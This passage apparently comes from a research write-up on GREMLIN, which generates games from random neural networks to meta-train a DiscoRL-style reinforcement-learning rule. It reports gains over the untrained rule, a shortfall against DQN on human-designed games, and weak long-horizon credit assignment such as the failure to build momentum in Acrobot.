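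Gaspard tried to generate that supply automatically. In GREMLIN, random neural networks define the games, including how each action changes the situation and what reward it earns. Gaspard kept 16 games in which learning clearly beat simple fixed behaviour, and trained a DiscoRL-style rule on them for about 616 GPU-hours. The trained rule beat its untrained version in all 26 games tested, including all six designed by people. On LunarLander, the average score rose from −185 to 47. But the rule scored below DQN on all six human-designed games, and it came from a single training run with far less experience than DiscoRL had.

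The generated games may also be too similar. They all last exactly 128 steps and give a reward at every step, so they do little to train a rule to credit an early action for a late result. In Acrobot, an agent has to build up momentum before it can reach the goal. With the GREMLIN rule, agents almost never managed this in the first 500,000 steps, but four out of five had learned it after four million.
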